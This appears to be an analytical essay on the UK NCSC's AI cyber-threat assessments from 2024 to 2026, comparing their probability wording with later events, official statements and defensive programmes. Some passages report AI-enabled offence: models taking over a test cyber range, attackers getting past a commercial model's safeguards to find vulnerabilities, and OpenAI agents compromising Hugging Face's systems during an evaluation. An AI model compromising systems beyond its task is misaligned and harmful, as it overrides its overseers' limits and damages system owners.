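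The written judgements don't quite match the table. The table shows moderate uplift in malware and exploits for the least skilled group, but the text describes any uplift in those areas as limited and highly likely to be restricted to attackers who are already capable. The table also shows "uplift" for the middle group in deceiving people and extracting data, while the text describes it as "moderate" for most of that group. Because the grades aren't defined by numbers, a one-step difference between two cells probably means little.

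The NCSC also assumed in its forecast that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative" AI, and warned that such a breakthrough could have major implications for malware and zero-day exploits. It expected defensive uses of AI to offset some of the harm but did not estimate how much.

### May 2025: vulnerabilities and automation

In 2024 the NCSC had expected AI to help attackers mainly with deceiving people. Sixteen months later, it judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps find vulnerabilities and build exploits. Attackers already needed only days to start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw, and AI would almost certainly shorten that time.

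The NCSC again set the top states apart from other attackers. It expected only highly capable states to "harness the full potential of AI in advanced cyber operations" in the near term, because only they had the necessary money, training data and expertise. Most other groups would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Novices, again starting from a low base, would get some uplift in opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

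The NCSC also thought it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated advanced attacks before 2027. Skilled people would still have to take part, though they would almost certainly keep trying to automate individual stages. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a 25 to 35 per cent chance. The judgement covers only advanced attacks, as simple ones have run without human help since the early worms.

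Some of the warnings were conditional. One was that there was a realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged behind or did not change. Quoting this warning without the condition makes it sound considerably stronger. For example, if the condition had a 60 per cent chance of being true, and critical systems would then have a 45 per cent chance of becoming more vulnerable, the chance of both would be only 27 per cent.

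The NCSC expected a "digital divide" in defence, with some systems keeping pace with attackers who use AI and a large proportion becoming more vulnerable. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It qualified its forecasts with a warning that "technical surprise is likely".

### November 2026: projections to 2028

The projections the NCSC published with its annual review in November 2026 are more specific about attackers and targets. According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, the agency considers it highly likely that:

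- attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028
- China, Russia and other states will by then routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue their geopolitical goals

Constantin also reports that the NCSC considers China better placed than any other country to attack such infrastructure with AI, and highly likely to intend to do so. The agency was almost certain that AI would act as a "force multiplier". The term suggests that AI adds to abilities attackers already have, but it does not indicate whether weak or strong attackers gain more.

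News reports changed the meaning of the first projection. As Constantin gives it, at least one attack is "highly likely", whether or not it succeeds. The headline of ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) presents the attacks as certain, though the article says "will likely face". Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, reports that infrastructure is likely to "fall victim to repeated" attacks. Both articles weaken "highly likely" to "likely".

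Even the original wording leaves room for argument about whether the projection has come true. "AI-powered malware" could mean ordinary malware written with a chatbot's help, which may already be common, or malware that consults a model while it runs, which is probably much rarer. It is also unclear whether a failed attack would count. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for a failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut power to 500,000 people. A similar failure involving ransomware and AI would satisfy one reading of the projection but not another.

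Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave an earlier, less dramatic projection in a 2026 speech. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the agency expected attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in outdated technology at scale. Horne called that "likely", whereas the November projections are "highly likely". The projections concern different events, so the stronger term does not show that the NCSC had become more pessimistic.

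The table compares the three assessments, using the annual review and reports of it for 2026.

| Question | January 2024 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will AI do to attacks overall? | Almost certainly increase their number and impact | Almost certainly make them more frequent and intense | Highly likely increase their speed, scale and efficiency |
| Will attackers use new methods? | Mostly improved versions of existing ones | Mostly improved versions of existing ones | Mostly improved versions of existing ones |
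| Who is best placed? | Highly capable states | Highly capable states | China, for attacks on critical infrastructure |
| What about defenders? | AI will offset some of the harm | Some will keep pace and many will not | They keep a structural advantage if they invest |

The tone changes most in the last row. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, had argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. Martin reports that the NCSC nevertheless expects, in its annual review, that the "structural advantage" will remain with defenders, because they run the systems under attack and can monitor them, alter them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The two views are compatible if Chismon was describing the next year or two and the review describes a longer period. The NCSC adds that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment.

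Britain has started to make that investment. In a project called DROMOS, the government used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks. The project began as a four-week pilot, later moved to live systems, and found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. The NCSC is also to get a £70 million centre that will use AI to find vulnerabilities across the economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, its planned national network of defensive agents. These projects may help defenders find flaws, but each system's owner still has to fix them.

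### December 2026: risk analyses out of date

Less than a month after the annual review, the NCSC published a post by Peter Haigh titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Haigh was responding to AISI's announcement that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC now considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

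An old risk analysis could mislead. Suppose a company decided in 2024 to keep an outdated server online. It estimated the chance of a break-in at 1 per cent a year, because only a skilled attacker would take the trouble, and the likely loss at £5 million. The expected loss was £50,000 a year, less than the cost of replacing the server. If cheap AI agents raise the chance to 10 per cent, the expected loss becomes £500,000 a year and the decision looks wrong, even though the server has not changed.

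The NCSC warns in the post that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework. Cyber Essentials is the government-backed standard for basic security, and the Framework is a more demanding set of standards used for essential services. It says defenders would likely be able to detect such attacks, but that this helps only if they respond in time.

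"Possible – perhaps likely" is not on the yardstick. "Possible" has no fixed range and "likely" starts at 55 per cent, so the phrase could mean anything from a small chance to about three in four. "A proportion" is just as vague and could mean one network in 50 or one in three. A post written within a day of a test result is naturally less precisely worded than a formal assessment, so its wording deserves less weight.

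The NCSC asks organisations to install patches within hours instead of days, take anything off the internet that does not need to be there, and remove old systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. It advises them to assume, until they remove such a system, that someone may already have broken into it. The NCSC acknowledges that little of this is new. The advice suggests that it expects the first serious harm in neglected systems that a persistent attacker with few resources could find.

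### Other governments

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, in June 2026. The heads of the agencies expect frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they write. They expect AI to improve defence "over time", but say it already increases the speed, scale and sophistication of threats.

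This is a call to action for business leaders, and it gives no probability for its central claim. The claim is also hard to test because the agencies do not define what would count as a transformation. Martin observed in September that the nature of the transformation remained unclear. The Zero Energy results came within six months and fit the prediction about capability better than any public evidence fits a prediction about harm.

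New Zealand's NCSC also explains in its guidance, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, that frontier AI can find software vulnerabilities efficiently, which helps developers but will let attackers exploit systems faster and on a larger scale. Martin reports similar warnings from beyond the alliance, by the chair of the G20's Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, and by China's top intelligence official.

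Some governments have revealed their conclusions through regulation. The European Union treats cyber offence as a systemic risk in its code of practice, and the United States briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. Both actions imply that officials take the capability of frontier models seriously, but neither shows which attackers officials expect to benefit.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts with the backing of many governments, is more cautious than the Five Eyes statement and leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. It appeared in early 2026, before Mythos Preview and the Astra models, so its caution partly reflects weaker evidence about what AI could do.

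### Where officials agree on who gains most

Officials agree most clearly that AI helps every kind of attacker and mostly makes familiar methods faster and cheaper. The NCSC has consistently expected the most capable states to benefit most from AI in advanced operations. The largest single improvement in its 2024 table is in the least skilled attackers' ability to deceive people, and in its 2025 assessment the NCSC again expects these attackers to improve from a low base.

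The two conclusions are consistent, because novices can improve proportionally more while states still do more additional damage. The NCSC has published no figures for either the improvement or the damage.

None of these bodies has gone as far as Anthropic, which concluded from its 2026 cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The NCSC's closest statement to this is its November report of a rise in AI-assisted attacks. According to Martin, the NCSC credited AI agents with speed, thoroughness and low cost, but not with new tools.

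### Which judgements have held up

The NCSC judgement that has held up best is that attackers would improve existing methods instead of inventing new ones. Constantin reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways: exploiting software exposed to the internet, phishing, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote access services. The AI-assisted attacks that followed in the autumn also relied on weaknesses defenders already knew about.

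ABC News reports the NCSC's view that attackers are more likely to use AI to scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. This judgement may not hold for much longer. A week before the report, governments and companies rushed to fix two critical flaws, found with AI's help, in a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. The discovery shows that AI can now help find new flaws, but it is consistent with the NCSC's view, because attackers have little need for new flaws while old ones still work.

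The prediction of more numerous and damaging attacks is harder to assess. In 2024 the NCSC said that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of operations would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. But such increases can have other causes. A ransomware gang, for example, might attack more companies because fewer victims pay. The clearest official report of a rise in AI-assisted attacks covers the period since September 2026, which is after the two years covered by the first assessment, and fits the 2025 assessment much better.

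Researchers have done little direct testing of the largest entry in the 2024 table, the "significant uplift" for weak attackers in deceiving people. The human trials mostly measured hacking. Researchers studying criminal forums found that AI made more difference to romance scams and social media bots than to novices' hacking, which is consistent with the 2024 entry. In SaferAI's risk models, amateur invoice fraud showed the largest increase in harm. But those estimates came from an AI model simulating experts, and it may have been trained on published assessments like the 2024 one, so they are weak independent support.

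The table's judgement that AI would give weak attackers "no uplift" in spreading through a network looks wrong, at least by the end of the NCSC's two-year forecast period. In January and February 2026, just as that period was ending, the low-to-medium-skilled attacker whom AWS investigated used AI to plan the next steps inside victims' networks and took over the account systems of several organisations. The judgement may have been correct for most of the two years, but later models can do far more than it allowed for. The attacks on Zero Energy started from inside the network and consisted largely of spreading through it.

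The strongest known capabilities have come from general-purpose commercial models, which anyone who gets past the safeguards can use. The Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, for example, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities with Claude. This also undermines the NCSC's reasons for expecting only highly capable states to use AI's full potential, since it assumed that attackers would need their own training data, expertise and large investments. The top states may still get more from AI than anyone else because they have better infrastructure, more staff and more ways to use what they steal, but that is a different argument from the one the NCSC made in 2025. The NCSC also judged that most other groups would adapt commercial and open models, which has proved correct.

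The forecast about automation is the hardest to score. By December 2026, AI models given only an objective could take over a well-defended test network, which is much closer to a fully automated advanced attack than the NCSC seems to have expected. But those models started inside the network, and nobody was trying to stop them. In the detailed public accounts of criminal and state attacks, people still set the goals or chose the targets. In the closest real case, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems while working on an evaluation, with no human attacker involved. If that counts as advanced, something the NCSC thought unlikely has happened. Even then, one such event would not show that the forecast was bad, because the forecast gave it a 25 to 35 per cent chance.

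The warning about technical surprise, however, was clearly justified. AISI repeatedly had to raise its forecasts of AI's cyber ability during 2026, and by December the NCSC was telling organisations that analyses from the same year as its second assessment were likely out of date.

### What secrecy prevents readers from checking

The minister Pat McFadden described the British government's release of the 2025 assessment as "declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reports. Declassification made the conclusions public but not the evidence. In its 2024 and 2025 assessments, the NCSC does not state which judgements rest on secret intelligence and which on published research. A judgement of "almost certain" could rest on intercepted messages between hackers or on a general impression from public papers.

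Readers therefore can't tell how much an official judgement adds to the public evidence. If the NCSC's analysts relied mainly on public trials and company reports to conclude that novices benefit from AI, their agreement with those sources is not independent evidence. Agreement between governments raises the same problem, because the Five Eyes share intelligence and their agencies may have relied on the same few reports.

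Secrecy makes claims about the top states the hardest to check. Few of their operations become public, as the experts RAND interviewed pointed out, so outsiders have little evidence to test the claim that China is best placed to use AI against infrastructure. Official judgements about these states are also potentially the most valuable, since an intelligence agency may have watched operations that no company or academic has seen. Claims about novices are easier to check, because researchers can recruit novices for a trial or read what they write on forums.

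The NCSC also publishes its assessments to persuade organisations to improve their security. Horne uses the annual review to criticise companies that have "got away with doing tech on the cheap". An agency with that aim may prefer to warn too early rather than too late. That is a reasonable policy for a security service, but it means readers should be careful about treating its warnings as neutral estimates.

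Published counts can be difficult to interpret. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. Eighty a year is about one and a half a week, but earlier in 2026 the press reported a rate of about four a week. The agency may have changed its definition, or the two figures may count different things. Unless outsiders know which, they can't use the figures to tell whether serious attacks are becoming more common.

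The NCSC could make its forecasts easier to check without exposing secret sources. It could publish the number of AI-assisted incidents it sees each quarter, define terms such as "AI-powered malware" in advance, and later report what share of its "highly likely" judgements came true. If that share were well below 80 per cent over several years, readers would know to give "highly likely" less weight, whatever evidence lay behind the judgements.
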